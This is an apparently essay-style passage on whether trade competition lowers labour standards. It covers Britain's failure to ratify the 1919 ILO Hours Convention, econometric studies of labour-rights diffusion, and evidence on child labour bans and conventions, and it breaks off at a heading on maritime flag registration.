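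Supporters of the Convention tried several times to change this. Shaw, Minister of Labour in the first Labour government, introduced a bill in July 1924, but the government fell before MPs could debate it. In May 1925 the Commons rejected a similar bill by 223 votes to 128. Press Association's *Forty-Eight Hour Week* reports that the Conservative who led the opposition to the bill expected it to cause unemployment and thought the Convention would work only if countries legislated simultaneously. Labour brought the bill back in April 1926, and one supporter argued that Britain had given its word in Washington and had to keep it (Hansard, 1926).

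In 1926 the Conservative government's new Minister of Labour, Arthur Steel-Maitland, invited his Belgian, French, German and Italian counterparts to London to agree on what the Convention meant. He opened the meeting by warning that doing nothing might lead to "a retrograde movement as a result of international competition". The Prime Minister had promised beforehand that Britain would ratify if the ministers agreed on the main points. They did, but Britain did not ratify. Belgium gave up waiting for the great powers and ratified without conditions that September, and France ratified conditionally in 1927. In March 1929 Steel-Maitland went to Geneva with about fifteen objections and asked for the Convention to be revised. The Commons debate that followed, in Hansard (1929), is the fullest statement of both sides.

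Some of Steel-Maitland's objections concerned existing British working arrangements rather than foreign competition. Certain industries worked 47 hours over five days and took all of Saturday off. This averaged 9.4 hours a day, over the Convention's daily limit of nine, even though the total was within its weekly limit. The government's lawyers advised that Britain could not ratify if its law permitted this. They also found that a national agreement between the railway companies and their unions would break the Convention, mainly because of overtime. Employers worried about this, and according to the Balfour Committee, an official inquiry into British industry and trade, the railway unions also thought that ratifying the text as it stood would endanger their agreement. Shaw replied that the London talks had settled the railway question, and that nobody could use the Convention to make existing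 conditions worse.

Percy Harris, a Liberal MP, suspected that employers also had a less respectable reason for avoiding a legal limit. He thought they accepted the 48-hour week but wanted to keep hours as a bargaining point in negotiations over pay and conditions. The employers' confederation's own delegate had voted for the Convention, but in 1927 the confederation had published a pamphlet against it.

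Both sides used competition as an argument. An MP with an interest in the Lancashire cotton trade, which was losing work to Japan, thought it absurd to sign a treaty that let the Japanese work 57 hours a week. He also quoted a French deputy who had gone through his country's exceptions, which let some flour millers work twelve hours a day all year round, and concluded that France really had "a nine-hour day without exceptions". A spokesman for the chambers of commerce pointed out that Czechoslovakia, which had ratified the convention, counted 29 kinds of industry, including jam-making, as continuous processes.

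Victor Cazalet, a Conservative who wanted Britain to ratify, drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Some German industries openly worked nine hours, he said, and that put pressure on British standards. Since 95% of British industry already met the Convention, he argued, Britain would lose little by ratifying and would benefit if Germany ratified too. He expected newspapers, foreign trade unions and the ILO to expose any country that cheated. A Labour MP added that Britain was in no position to lecture others. Critics faulted France for allowing 200 hours of overtime a year, but the British engineering agreement allowed 30 a month, or 360 a year.

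I think Cazalet's reasoning fits Britain's position better only if other countries applied the treaty as strictly as Britain would have.

Steel-Maitland doubted that they would. He argued that phrases such as "hours of work" and "intermittent work" were so vague that a lax reading would make ratification worthless. English cotton mills, for example, counted the time spent cleaning machines as working time, while mills on the continent added it on top of working hours. The Balfour Committee took a position between those of the two men. It held that an international standard of hours would help Britain compete, but it wanted a revised Convention.

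The government's conduct gives some reason to doubt that wording was the only problem. In Geneva the French and German ministers offered to attach the London agreement to the Convention as a protocol. Steel-Maitland told MPs that Britain would have accepted a binding agreement on the London points in 1926, but according to Shaw he rejected this offer. Ministers had also lengthened the coal miners' day in 1926, to as much as eight hours and fifty minutes including time spent going up and down the shaft. Harris recalled that they had justified this by pointing to conditions in Poland. If he was right, a government that professed to support the eight-hour day had lowered a protection because of a competitor. Ministers had little evidence on whether longer hours abroad harmed British trade. When an MP asked about this in 1925, the minister replied that the answer depended on too many uncertainties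 to give an opinion (Hansard, 1925).

Britain lost the vote on revision. Shaw described Britain as completely isolated, but Steel-Maitland pointed out that eight of the ten governments that voted had backed his resolution. Workers' and employers' delegates also had votes under the ILO's tripartite system, and the workers helped defeat the resolution by voting against it while the employers abstained. Labour returned to office in June 1929 and left in 1931 without ratifying the convention, and no British government has ratified it since, so the obstacles can't all have been Conservative excuses.

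### Eight-hour laws without the treaty

The eight-hour day spread while governments were still arguing over whether to ratify the Convention. In March 1924 Shaw listed fourteen countries, including Germany, Sweden, Spain and Switzerland, that had introduced eight-hour laws or regulations of varying scope since the end of the war (Hansard, 1924). Of these, only Czechoslovakia had ratified the Convention. France, Belgium, Italy, Japan and Poland also limited hours by law or decree. Britain's 48-hour week came mostly through agreements between employers and unions. Scott and Spadavecchia (2011), in *Did the 48‐hour week damage Britain's industrial competitiveness?*, note that almost all other industrialised nations introduced the 48-hour week, generally with much larger cuts in hours than Britain's.

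Some of these laws were under way before the delegates reached Washington. *journee de 8h*, a French account of the 1919 law, describes how the labour minister held discreet talks with leading employers that February and convened a commission of officials, employers and unions in March, before the ILO existed. The government had already decided on the principle and left the three groups to negotiate the content.

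This fits poorly with the founders' prediction that countries would hold back without a binding agreement. Yet it doesn't show that a country could safely act alone, because hardly any did. Governments faced the same demands from workers after the war and cut hours within a year or two of one another, so each could see its competitors taking on a similar cost. They had also just signed a peace treaty that named the eight-hour day as a goal. Many may have been willing to act as long as others did too, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. The treaty and the Washington Conference could have encouraged even countries that never ratified the convention to act, by making it likely that others would. Their contribution is hard to separate from the effects of unions and the fear of unrest.

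National laws were also easier to weaken. Besides the nine-hour days in Germany and the longer shifts in British mines, Shaw told MPs of a firm in Bolton that had gone back to 55½ hours a week. Ratification would at least have stopped a government from lawfully abandoning the standard at short notice. A member could not give notice to leave until June 1931, ten years after the Convention came into force, and the notice took another year to take effect. But the Convention's loose exceptions would have let governments extend hours in many trades without leaving. Nobody in the 1929 debate compared actual hours in countries that had ratified with hours in those that hadn't, which would have been a better test of the treaty than its wording.

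### Ratifications and working hours since

A New Zealand parliamentary paper of 1948, *List of Conventions Giving Number of Ratifications of Each Convention*, lists 25 ratifications for the Hours Convention. Four of the other five Conventions from the Washington Conference had between 30 and 32. The ILO had adopted a Convention on a forty-hour week in 1935, but by 1948 most of the large industrial states still had not ratified the 48-hour one.

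The total had risen to 52 by 2013, mostly through ratifications by developing countries. Guatemala and Malta ratified it in June 1988, and the only later additions were the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which took over Czechoslovakia's commitment in 1993. New Zealand withdrew in 1989. Britain and Germany have still not ratified it, so the condition that France set in 1927 has not been met.

The standard has spread much further than the treaty. According to the UN Global Compact, a United Nations initiative on responsible business, most countries now have a legal limit of 48 hours a week or less, and in most countries people work less than that. Those figures don't show the divide between workers with very long hours and workers whose hours are short or unpredictable, and the 1919 Convention covers only the problem of long hours.

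## Measuring whether trade competition lowers labour standards

Ministers in the 1920s often said that foreign competition held them back, but they had no good way to measure whether it did. Researchers could not test the claim properly until the mid-2000s, when they had yearly scores of how well each country respected workers' rights. Their results conflict. One study found that countries relax enforcement when others do, but a later one found no such link between export competitors. There is also evidence that trade can raise standards.

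### How the test works

If there is a race to the bottom, a country should treat its workers worse after its competitors have done so. Researchers look for this with an equation that predicts each country's labour score from the scores of its competitors:

L(i,t) = β × Σ w(i,j) L(j,t−1) + φ L(i,t−1) + controls + c(i) + p(t) + error

L(i,t) is country i's score in year t, and a higher score means better protection. The sum (Σ) adds up the previous year's scores of all other countries j, each weighted by w(i,j), which reflects how closely j competes with i. A close rival therefore counts for more than a country that sells different goods. Researchers want to estimate β, which measures how far i's score moves when its competitors' combined score moves by one point. The φ term accounts for the influence of i's own previous score, since most countries treat workers much as they did the year before.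 The controls include income, population and democracy. c(i) captures lasting differences between countries, and p(t) captures changes that affect all of them in the same period.

Suppose country A has two competitors, B with a weight of 0.7 and C with a weight of 0.3. B's score falls from 20 to 16 while C's stays at 24, so their weighted average drops from 21.2 to 18.4. If β is 0.4, A's score should fall by about 1.1 points (0.4 × 2.8). If β is zero, A's score does not respond to its competitors' scores. A positive β does not prove a race to the bottom, because it also means that A's score rises when B's does.

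Another difficulty is that countries A and B influence each other. Researchers therefore look for "instruments", factors that change B's labour practices but don't directly affect A's, such as the ideology of B's government. If a change of government in B alters how B treats unions, and A's practices then move the same way, A is probably responding to B.

### Evidence of a race in enforcement

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, applied this kind of test to 135 countries over 17 years to study competition for foreign investment. They found that when other countries cut their standards, a country tended to cut its own. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, and strongest among developing countries that already had weak standards.

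Their scores came from an index by the political scientists Layna Mosley and Saika Uno. It records 37 kinds of violation of the rights to organise, bargain and strike, using reports by the US State Department, the ILO's supervisory committees and an international union confederation. The violations include legal restrictions, such as a ban on unions, and abuses in practice, such as the arrest or murder of union members. A country gets the same mark for one murdered organiser as for fifty. The index does not cover pay, hours or safety.

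An earlier version of the study, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), estimates the size of the effect in a slightly larger sample of 148 countries. Davies and Vadlamannati weighted each competitor by its GDP, reasoning that governments pay most attention to large economies, which also attract the most investment. They estimated β at 0.41, so a fall of one standard deviation (2.4 points) in other countries' scores went with a fall of about one point in a country's own score, or 3.8% of the average. The figure was 5.1% among countries with below-median standards. Among the rest, only enforcement responded, by 0.8%. Laws showed no significant link with these weights. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments keep good laws to satisfy foreign critics, then ignore violations to please investors.

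The GDP weights are a weakness because the same few large economies dominate every country's average of its competitors, making that average almost the same for everyone in any given year. If a debt crisis weakened unions in many countries at once, the result could look like countries copying one another. The usual remedy is to allow for each year separately, but when Davies and Vadlamannati tried this, β turned strongly negative. They argued that the remedy distorts the result because each country's average omits its own score, so within a single year high scorers automatically face lower averages than low scorers. They allowed for a steady trend over time instead. They also pointed out that standards fell at similar rates in the weak and strong groups, while only the weak group responded much to competitors. This supports their case, but a steady trend cannot account for a sudden shock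 that hit the weak group hardest.

Politicians who believe that weaker labour standards attract investment might cut protections even if they are wrong. Researchers disagree on whether the belief is correct, but Davies and Vadlamannati did not need to show that it is.

### No race among export competitors

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested competition for exports instead. They used a version of Mosley's index for 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, and a coarser five-level score of union rights in practice for 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. They estimated β at 0.004 in the first panel (standard error 0.025) and −0.025 in the second (standard error 0.060). The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and researchers usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least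 about twice its standard error. Both of these estimates are less than half their standard errors in size. The 0.004 can't be compared directly with Davies and Vadlamannati's 0.41, because the two studies scale their weights differently.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argue that a study's result depends on five design choices, the first of which they call directionality. Earlier studies combined years when competitors' practices improved with years when they worsened, so the positive link they found could have come from countries following one another upwards. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi kept only the cases in which competitors' practices had, on balance, worsened since the previous year.

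Specificity and proportionality both concern who competes with whom. An earlier study of export competition sorted all goods into ten broad categories, one of which contains both cork products and steel. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used the next level of detail in the same United Nations classification, which separates the two. They also gave large exporters more weight, because a change in China threatens a small exporter such as Cambodia more than a change in Cambodia threatens China.

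Their fourth choice was to let countries differ in how exposed they are to competition. Researchers often scale the weights to add up to one for every country, which treats North Korea as if it depended on world markets as much as South Korea does. The last choice was how to deal with endogeneity, which arises here because a country and its competitors can influence each other. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used competitors' government ideology and level of democracy as instruments. Davies and Vadlamannati had also used instruments, so this choice distinguishes the two studies less than the others do.

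Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi then reversed these choices one by one, and the result hardly changed. They still found no significant link when they added the years of improvement, ignored export volumes or dropped the instruments. Giving all countries equal exposure produced a significant negative link in one panel. Only using the ten broad categories produced a positive link, which was weak and appeared in just one version of one panel. None of the five choices alone therefore explains why earlier studies found a race to the bottom. The results may differ from Davies and Vadlamannati's because governments might respond differently to competition for investors than to competition for export orders. Another possible reason is that the GDP weights don't reflect what a country sells.

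Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for regulatory chill, which some legal scholars had thought impossible to prove. They reasoned that if fear of competitors stops governments from improving labour standards, governments should improve theirs once their competitors have done so. They found no sign of this. But their test only works if some governments improve their standards first. If every government is waiting for the others, as several said they were in the 1920s, there are few improvements to respond to, and the test will probably miss the chill.

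### What a study of union rights can miss

The founders' argument was about costs, so union rights are not the best test of it. A limit on hours or a rule on overtime pay can cost an employer money from the first day, but a legal right to strike costs nothing until workers use it.

*Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument* (Messerschmidt and Janz, 2023) separates union rights from rules on working conditions. Their 2020 working paper covers the laws of 75 developing countries between 1982 and 2010. Countries with more foreign investment had stronger rights to organise and strike, but when more investment flowed in, legal protection on hours, dismissal and contracts tended to be weaker. This second link was smaller, and it did not appear when they used the total stock of foreign investment instead of the yearly flow. They cite Colombia and Guatemala in the early 1990s and Panama later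 in the decade, which all strengthened union rights while loosening the rules on working conditions. The study compares each country's laws with its investment, not with its competitors' laws, so it does not show that governments were reacting to one another.

A score for a whole country can also hide competition inside it. Lim (2023), in *Fragmented Labor Regime*, argues that Chinese regions loosened labour regulation as they competed for foreign investment, and that this led to worker protests. In supply chains, competition may put pressure on factories even if no government changes its policy. Anner (2015), in *Stopping the Race to the Bottom*, blames falling standards in Asia on freer trade combined with the growing power of multinationals that buy from local suppliers. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi accept that their results don't settle what happens at that level.

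Im and McLaren (2023), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, question whether β measures the right thing. It measures how strongly countries react to one another, but the public argument is about whether more globalisation lowers standards. Two countries might copy each other closely and still have the same level of protection after shipping costs fall as they had before. Im and McLaren also warn that investment and rights can be correlated without one causing the other. For example, a new pro-business government may cut both company taxes and union rights, and investors may come for the lower taxes. When they tried to isolate the effect of globalisation, they found little evidence that it moves labour rights in either direction. Their 2021 draft found tentative signs that it raises standards where a country's rivals for investment are nearby and lowers them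 where the rivals are far away, but both effects were small.

### Pressure to raise standards

Exporters' customers may want better labour standards. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, looked for a "California effect", named after the state whose strict exhaust rules led carmakers elsewhere to build cleaner cars. They studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, using the same index as Davies and Vadlamannati. For each country, they averaged the scores of its export destinations, weighted by each destination's share of its exports.

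Where this average was one point higher for labour law, the exporting country's score for law was about 0.3 points higher three years later. For practice the figure was 0.13, with no significant effect after one or two years. A country's total trade had no significant effect on either score. When Greenhill and colleagues controlled for differences between years, the effect on practice disappeared but the effect on law remained. The result for law still relies heavily on differences between countries. When they controlled for those differences, it was significant only if they also dropped income and population from the equation.

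Cambodia shows how such pressure can work. From 1999 to 2004 the United States let in more Cambodian textiles in return for a guarantee that Cambodia would enforce its labour laws, and ILO monitors helped check the factories. Textiles and clothing brought in 80% of the country's export earnings. Compliance was incomplete, but Greenhill and colleagues cite studies that found generally good respect for union rights and working conditions. Few trade agreements have offered such a direct reward or sent in outside monitors.

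More recent evidence on trade agreements is less encouraging. *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026) covers 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021. It found that enforceable labour clauses improved labour rights in law but had no detectable effect in practice, so the gap between the two grew. Unenforceable clauses improved neither. This fits the older studies, in which a country's customers seem to influence its laws, while its competitors seem to influence how it enforces them. Foreign buyers can read a statute much more easily than they can find out what happens in a factory. However, the paper's literature review reports that Bazillier and Rana (2025) found improvements in practice too, under agreements that set up institutions for cooperation.

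Trade also helped to spread labour law before the ILO existed. *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2009) studied five kinds of law in 17 countries between 1881 and 1913: a minimum working age, limits on women's hours, a ban on women's night work, factory inspection and accident compensation. A country was more likely to adopt a law that another already had if trade between the two was cheap and plentiful, especially in Europe. European countries sold one another specialised goods, such as fine textiles, that were hard to sell elsewhere, so a threat to shut them out was serious. Canada, by contrast, could sell its wheat anywhere, and those exports held up when Germany began a trade war against it in 1903.

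Governments openly used access to their markets to bargain for higher labour standards abroad. After a long tariff war, France agreed in 1904 to lower some duties on Italian goods and give Italian migrants the same benefits as French workers, in return for Italy's commitment to raise its labour standards. French exports to Italy later rose by 61% and Italian exports to France by about 20%. Huberman and Meissner estimate that such labour treaties across Europe increased exports between the partners by about 35%.

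But trade spread only the cheaper laws, on factory inspection and accident compensation. It had no significant effect on limits on women's and children's work, which cost employers more. The method also recorded only whether countries adopted laws, so it could not detect governments loosening existing ones. Huberman and Meissner describe such a case. In 1889 Finland limited children aged 12 to 14 to six and a half hours of work a day. Exporters complained that they were losing ground to rivals, and two years later the government raised the limit to eight and a half. Sweden then lengthened the day for 13-year-olds from six hours to ten.

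### The objection that common standards are protectionism

Poor countries have often suspected that richer ones want common labour standards to keep out poor countries' goods. In the cloth example, suppose B is poor and its main advantage is cheap labour. If A's mill owners and unions persuade their government to tax B's cloth until B matches A's conditions, A's mills keep their orders, but B's workers may end up in farming or street trading, where conditions are worse and no inspector visits.

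Governments tried early on to write labour standards into trade rules. In the Havana Charter of 1948, quoted in *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021), they recognised that unfair labour conditions "create difficulties in international trade", but the charter never took effect. The question returned after the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995. The United States was among those that favoured linking trade to labour standards, while many developing countries opposed it. At Singapore in December 1996, WTO ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards but named the ILO as the body to deal with them. They rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and agreed that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question".

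WTO rules generally do not let a country block imports because of how foreign workers were treated, except for goods made by prisoners. Importing countries can still withdraw trade preferences such as lower tariffs. Greenhill and colleagues count 42 developing countries whose labour rights the United States reviewed between 1984 and 2000 under a scheme of lower tariffs. The United States suspended preferences for thirteen of them. Its own industries competed with those of the countries it reviewed.

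Supporters of common standards reply that the core standards cover union rights and bargaining, forced labour, child labour and discrimination, but do not set wages, so a poor country can respect all of them and still pay much less than a rich one. Ratifying a Convention is also voluntary. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries with weak standards responded to one another and not to countries with strong ones, which gives the reply some support. If they are right, common minimum standards would mostly protect poor countries from being undercut by other poor countries.

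Mixed motives remain a problem for this reply. LeClercq (2026), in *Workers' Empowerment as U.S. Trade Policy*, argues that higher wages and better conditions abroad would protect American workers from unfair competition. Foreign workers could gain from such a policy too, but an exporting government will notice that it is meant to protect American jobs. The objection is also much stronger for expensive standards, such as rules on hours or dismissal, which seem most exposed to competition and can take away part of a poor country's cost advantage. The Hours Convention's easier terms for Japan and India were an early attempt to deal with this problem.

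### Where the founding claim holds

The ILO founders' claim that trade competition lowers labour standards is too strong as a general statement. The best test of export competition found no race to the bottom in union rights. Before 1914, trade also helped countries copy one another's laws on factory inspection and accident compensation.

The claim is more convincing for protections that raise costs immediately, such as limits on hours, and for enforcement in countries that already have weak standards and compete for the same investment. Even there, the evidence is thin and consists mainly of one disputed statistical link, a study of investment and labour law, and cases such as Finland's. The argument therefore applies better to the Hours Convention of 1919 than to Convention No. 87 on freedom of association, which has about three times as many ratifications. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest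 that future studies look at hours, wages and workplace safety, which would test the founders' fear more directly.

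## Child labour: conventions and rising incomes

The share of the world's children in child labour roughly halved between 2000 and 2024. In 2020 the Convention against the worst forms of child labour became the first ILO Convention to be ratified by every member. But most of the evidence suggests that the decline was due to rising incomes, and ratification seems to have had little effect on how many children work. Economists mainly attribute child labour to family poverty, which would lead families to send children to work whatever foreign competitors did.

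### How many children work

In *Child Labour* (2025), which has the latest global figures, the ILO and UNICEF cover children aged 5 to 17 and use a different definition of child labour for each age group. For children under 12, any employment counts, including unpaid work on the family's farm. Children aged 12 to 14 count if they work at least 14 hours a week or do hazardous work. For those aged 15 to 17, only hazardous work counts. Hazardous work means mining, quarrying, construction, any of 41 listed occupations, or working 43 hours or more a week.

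| Year | Child labour (millions) | Share of all children | Hazardous work (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 245.5 | 16.0% | 170.5 |
| 2004 | 222.3 | 14.2% | 128.4 |
| 2008 | 215.2 | 13.6% | 115.3 |
| 2012 | 168.0 | 10.6% | 85.3 |
| 2016 | 151.6 | 9.6% | 72.5 |
| 2020 | 160.0 | 9.6% | 79.0 |
| 2024 | 137.6 | 7.8% | 54.0 |

If the rate had stayed at its 2000 level, about 282 million children would have been in child labour in 2024, more than twice the actual number. The estimates are rough, because surveys from 107 countries cover 60% of the world's children and a statistical model fills in the rest. Better surveys now find cases that earlier ones missed, so the real fall may have been larger. Including long hours of housework at home, which the figures leave out, would raise the rate for children under 15 from 8% to 11%, and slightly more girls than boys would be counted as in child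 labour.

Agriculture accounts for 61% of child labour, most of it on smallholdings and farms that feed the family. Industry, which includes mining, construction and factories, accounts for 13%. Competition for export orders can directly explain only a small part of child labour.

### The two Conventions

A state that ratifies Convention No. 138, adopted in 1973, must set a minimum age for work. This can't be lower than the age at which compulsory schooling ends, and is normally at least 15. Poorer countries may start at 14 and may exempt small family farms that produce for local consumption. Governments can allow light work from 13, or from 12 where the general minimum is 14, if it doesn't harm a child's health or schooling. The minimum for hazardous work is normally 18.

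Convention No. 182 of 1999 is narrower. It requires immediate action against the worst forms of child labour, and it covers everyone under 18. These forms include slavery, trafficking, debt bondage, forced recruitment into armed conflict, prostitution, and the use of children in crimes such as drug trafficking. They also include hazardous work, but each government decides what counts as hazardous after consulting employers and unions.

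Tonga became the 187th and last ILO member to ratify the convention on the worst forms of child labour on 4 August 2020. According to UN News' *Convention on worst forms of child labour receives universal ratification*, no ILO Convention had been ratified so quickly. The Hours Convention had only 52 ratifications after more than ninety years. It probably helped that no government wants to defend child slavery, and that a state can ratify without giving up anything its exporters depend on.

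Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed the news, saying that ratification prompts national reforms and brings concrete change. There is good support for the claim about reforms. According to the review *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?*, most countries now have a minimum working age, and their laws typically follow the two Conventions. But the laws usually exempt family farms and businesses that do not regularly hire outsiders, where most child labour takes place. If governments in poor countries enforced the limit, paid work would jump at the age when it becomes legal, but it generally does not.

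### The Basu and Van model

*The Economics of Child Labor* (Basu and Van, 1998) makes the best-known economic argument both for and against a ban. It assumes that parents send their children to work only when the family's other income is very low, and that adults can do the work that children do. Child labour then pushes down adult wages, and those low wages are why parents send their children to work.

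Suppose that 100 families each need $10 a day and have one adult, who always works, and one child, who can do half an adult's work. The adult wage is $22 a day minus 10 cents for every unit of labour on offer, with an adult supplying one unit and a child half. If only the adults work, there are 100 units and the wage is $12, so parents can keep their children at home. If the children work too, there are 150 units, and an adult earns $7 and a child $3.50. A family can't live on $7, so parents keep sending their children to work, which keeps the adult wage at $7.

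Either state can last. A single family that withdrew its child from the low-wage economy would have to live on $7, but all families would be better off if they all did so. The families are in an assurance game, much like governments that would shorten the working day if they knew that others would. A ban solves the problem by withdrawing all the children at once. Family income rises from $10.50 to $12, and if the government later repealed the ban, no parent would want to send a child back to work.

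Now take a less productive economy, where the adult wage is $12 minus 4 cents per unit of labour.

| | First economy | Poorer economy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult wage if children work | $7.00 | $6.00 |
| Child's wage | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| Family income if children work | $10.50 | $9.00 |
| Family income under a ban | $12.00 | $8.00 |

In the poorer economy, the ban raises the adult wage from $6 to $8, but the family loses the child's $3 and ends up $1 worse off. The family still needs $10, so parents will try to evade the law, and the children will return to work if the government repeals it. In the model, a ban hurts families when the new adult wage is below both subsistence and what parent and child used to earn together.

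A ban that covers only some employers can fail even in the first economy. Adults supply 100 of the 150 units of labour, so they can fill every job in up to two thirds of the firms. If the government bans child labour in those firms, adults move into them and children move to the others, and wages and the number of working children stay the same. With a slightly wider ban, all the children may keep working in the remaining firms for lower wages. Basu and Van cite a newspaper commentary on Bangladesh, where garment factories dismissed their child workers when the US Congress was considering a ban on imports made by children. Some of the children ended up breaking bricks or in prostitution.

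Basu and Van prove that an economy can have two lasting states, but they don't show that any particular country does. They guess that Britain had only the bad state in the early nineteenth century, both states around 1850, and only the good one by 1900. Their first assumption has better support, since even in very poor countries, children from families that are not poor seldom work. There are exceptions, because a family that acquires some land may have more work for its children.

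### What happens when incomes rise

When Vietnam opened up its rice trade in the 1990s, the price of rice rose. Eric Edmonds and Nina Pavcnik followed the same Vietnamese households over several years and found that child labour fell more where the price rose more. The price rise could account for almost half of the national decline in child labour. Older girls benefited most, and more of them went to school. Higher prices also made children's work worth more, which could have drawn more of them into the fields, but most rural households grew rice, and their extra income evidently mattered more. A similar price rise would do less for families that buy their rice.

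According to *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2009), Edmonds and Pavcnik also compared countries and found that those that trade more have less child labour, mainly because they are richer. After controlling for income, there is no robust link in either direction. If competition for exports were a major cause of child labour, the countries that trade most should have more of it than others at the same income.

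### What bans and ratification have done

American states passed minimum-age laws around 1900. In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999), Carolyn Moehling compared 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds in states with and without a minimum age of 14, which protected only the younger group. She found that the laws contributed little to the fall in child labour at the time. Other economists have found that American child labour laws were effective in the early twentieth century. Both findings may be right, since later laws often came with stricter school attendance rules.

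In *The Effect of ILO Minimum Age Conventions on Child Labor and School Attendance*, Boockmann (2010) compared countries and found that by 1990 those that had ratified ILO minimum-age Conventions had no less child labour, and no higher school attendance, than those that had not. He also found little sign, in data on individual children from the 1990s, that Convention No. 138 had raised attendance among those it protected. These are the most direct tests of ratification, but they use old data. Most countries ratified No. 138 only from the late 1990s onwards, and No. 182 did not yet exist in 1990. The comparison of countries could also hide a benefit if governments with worse problems were more likely to ratify.

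India's 1986 ban on child labour seems to have increased it. The law prohibited employers in certain industries from hiring children under 14, but left out farming and family workshops. In *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020) used employment surveys from before and after the ban to compare children of the same age with and without siblings young enough for the ban to cover. This avoided comparing children under 14 with older ones, whose work may have been changing for other reasons. After the ban, children's wages fell relative to those of adults, and children in the affected families became more likely to work.

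The likely explanation is that employers who risked a fine paid children less. If a family needs $3 a day from a child who earns $1 an hour, the child works three hours. If the wage drops to 75 cents, the child has to work four, or a brother or sister has to help. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that fewer children enrolled in school and households spent less, ate fewer calories and owned fewer assets. Their results count against a partial, weakly enforced ban in a poor country. In their VoxEU article, *Why do bans increase child labour*, they said they were not arguing against all government action, and suggested cash payments to families and spending on education.

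Mexico had a better result when it raised its minimum working age from 14 to 15 in 2015, the year it ratified Convention No. 138, and introduced stricter penalties. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores (2022), in *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, compared teenagers born on either side of the cut-off date. The change reduced work and increased school enrolment, though only by a percentage point or two. Mexico was much richer than India had been in 1986 and had spent years paying poor parents to keep their children in school, so a ban was less likely to leave families short of food. The study measures the effect of the new law and its penalties, which Mexico could have introduced without ratifying the convention.

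### Can foreign pressure delay a ban?

Doepke and Zilibotti argue that foreign pressure can weaken domestic support for a ban on child labour. In their model, the natural supporters of a ban are unskilled workers whose own children go to school, because they would earn more if they didn't have to compete with other people's children for jobs. Unskilled parents who depend on their children's wages oppose a ban. As technology raises the reward for education, more parents send their children to school, and eventually supporters outnumber opponents.

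Suppose foreign buyers then refuse goods made by children. The children leave the export factories for family farms, where they mind animals while adults do the heavy work. They no longer compete with adults and may even make them more productive, so adult workers lose their reason to campaign for a general ban.

Doepke and Zilibotti simulated such an economy. At first about 45% of unskilled parents educate their children. With no foreign pressure, the share passes 50% in the fifth period and workers vote for a ban. If foreigners impose a standard on exports in the second period, the ban never comes and the child labour rate stays above 10%. If the pressure instead falls on the whole economy, through a penalty equal to a 20% tax on child labour in every sector, the ban comes earlier, in the third period.

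A period in this model is a generation, so the lost ban would have come roughly a century after the start. Until then, the export standard reduces child labour and raises adult wages. A government could reasonably accept that benefit without worrying about losing a ban several generations later. The parameters also don't describe any real country. Doepke and Zilibotti point out that unions in many developing countries are too weak to win a ban even with majority support, and that foreign pressure might help them against business lobbies. Their model also omits moral objections to child labour, although many people who would gain nothing from a ban support one.

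The argument applies more to boycotts and trade sanctions than to ILO Conventions, which are not limited to exports. The difference may be smaller in practice, because labour inspectors can visit a garment factory much more easily than thousands of family farms. If they inspect only the factories, a general ban will displace children in much the same way.

### How much credit the Conventions deserve

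The regional figures suggest that rising incomes contributed most to the worldwide decline in child labour, though nobody has worked out the exact share of each cause. The ILO and UNICEF report that the child labour rate in Asia and the Pacific fell from 13.3% in 2008 to 3.1% in 2024, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell only from 25.3% to 21.5%. Average income in Asia and the Pacific nearly tripled between 2000 and 2024, from about $6,200 to $16,900, while in sub-Saharan Africa it rose from $3,200 to $4,400. Governments in both regions have the same obligations under Convention No. 182. Income was not the only difference, since Africa's child population grew quickly and child labour is more common in countries at war.

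Schooling probably helped, but by itself it does not explain much of the difference between the regions. The share of children finishing primary school in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 46% in 2000 to 69% in 2024, a larger gain than in Asia, yet child labour fell much less there. Over two thirds of child labourers of compulsory school age also attend school. The effect of schooling is also hard to separate from that of income, because richer parents can more easily do without a child's wages and richer governments can build more schools.

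The Conventions themselves seem to have contributed little, probably mostly through national laws. Their contribution may grow as countries get richer. Doepke and Zilibotti note that enforcing minimum ages and compulsory schooling was a decisive step in countries that eliminated child labour, even where rising incomes had started the decline. A treaty that gets such laws passed early could be useful later, when families can afford to obey them. At the Marrakech conference on child labour in February 2026, union delegates put more weight on parents' wages, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026).

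Universal ratification is weak evidence that Convention No. 182 worked, partly because it leaves no non-ratifying countries for comparison. The global series also starts in 2000, the year the Convention came into force, so it can't show whether the decline in child labour sped up afterwards. Between 2016 and 2020, as the last members were ratifying, the number of children in child labour rose by more than eight million. States that had already ended the worst forms could ratify with almost no change in practice, and so could states that did not intend to enforce the rules.

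## The Maritime Labour Convention and inspection in port

A mill owner who wants to escape country A's ten-hour day has to build another mill in country B. A shipowner only has to register the ship there, because the law on board is mainly that of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The ILO responded in 2006 with the Maritime Labour Convention, which also relies on inspections by the countries whose ports the ship visits. States with over 96% of the world's shipping tonnage have now ratified it. Even so, shipowners abandoned more than 6,000 seafarers in 2025, the most on record.

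### Choosing a law by choosing a flag

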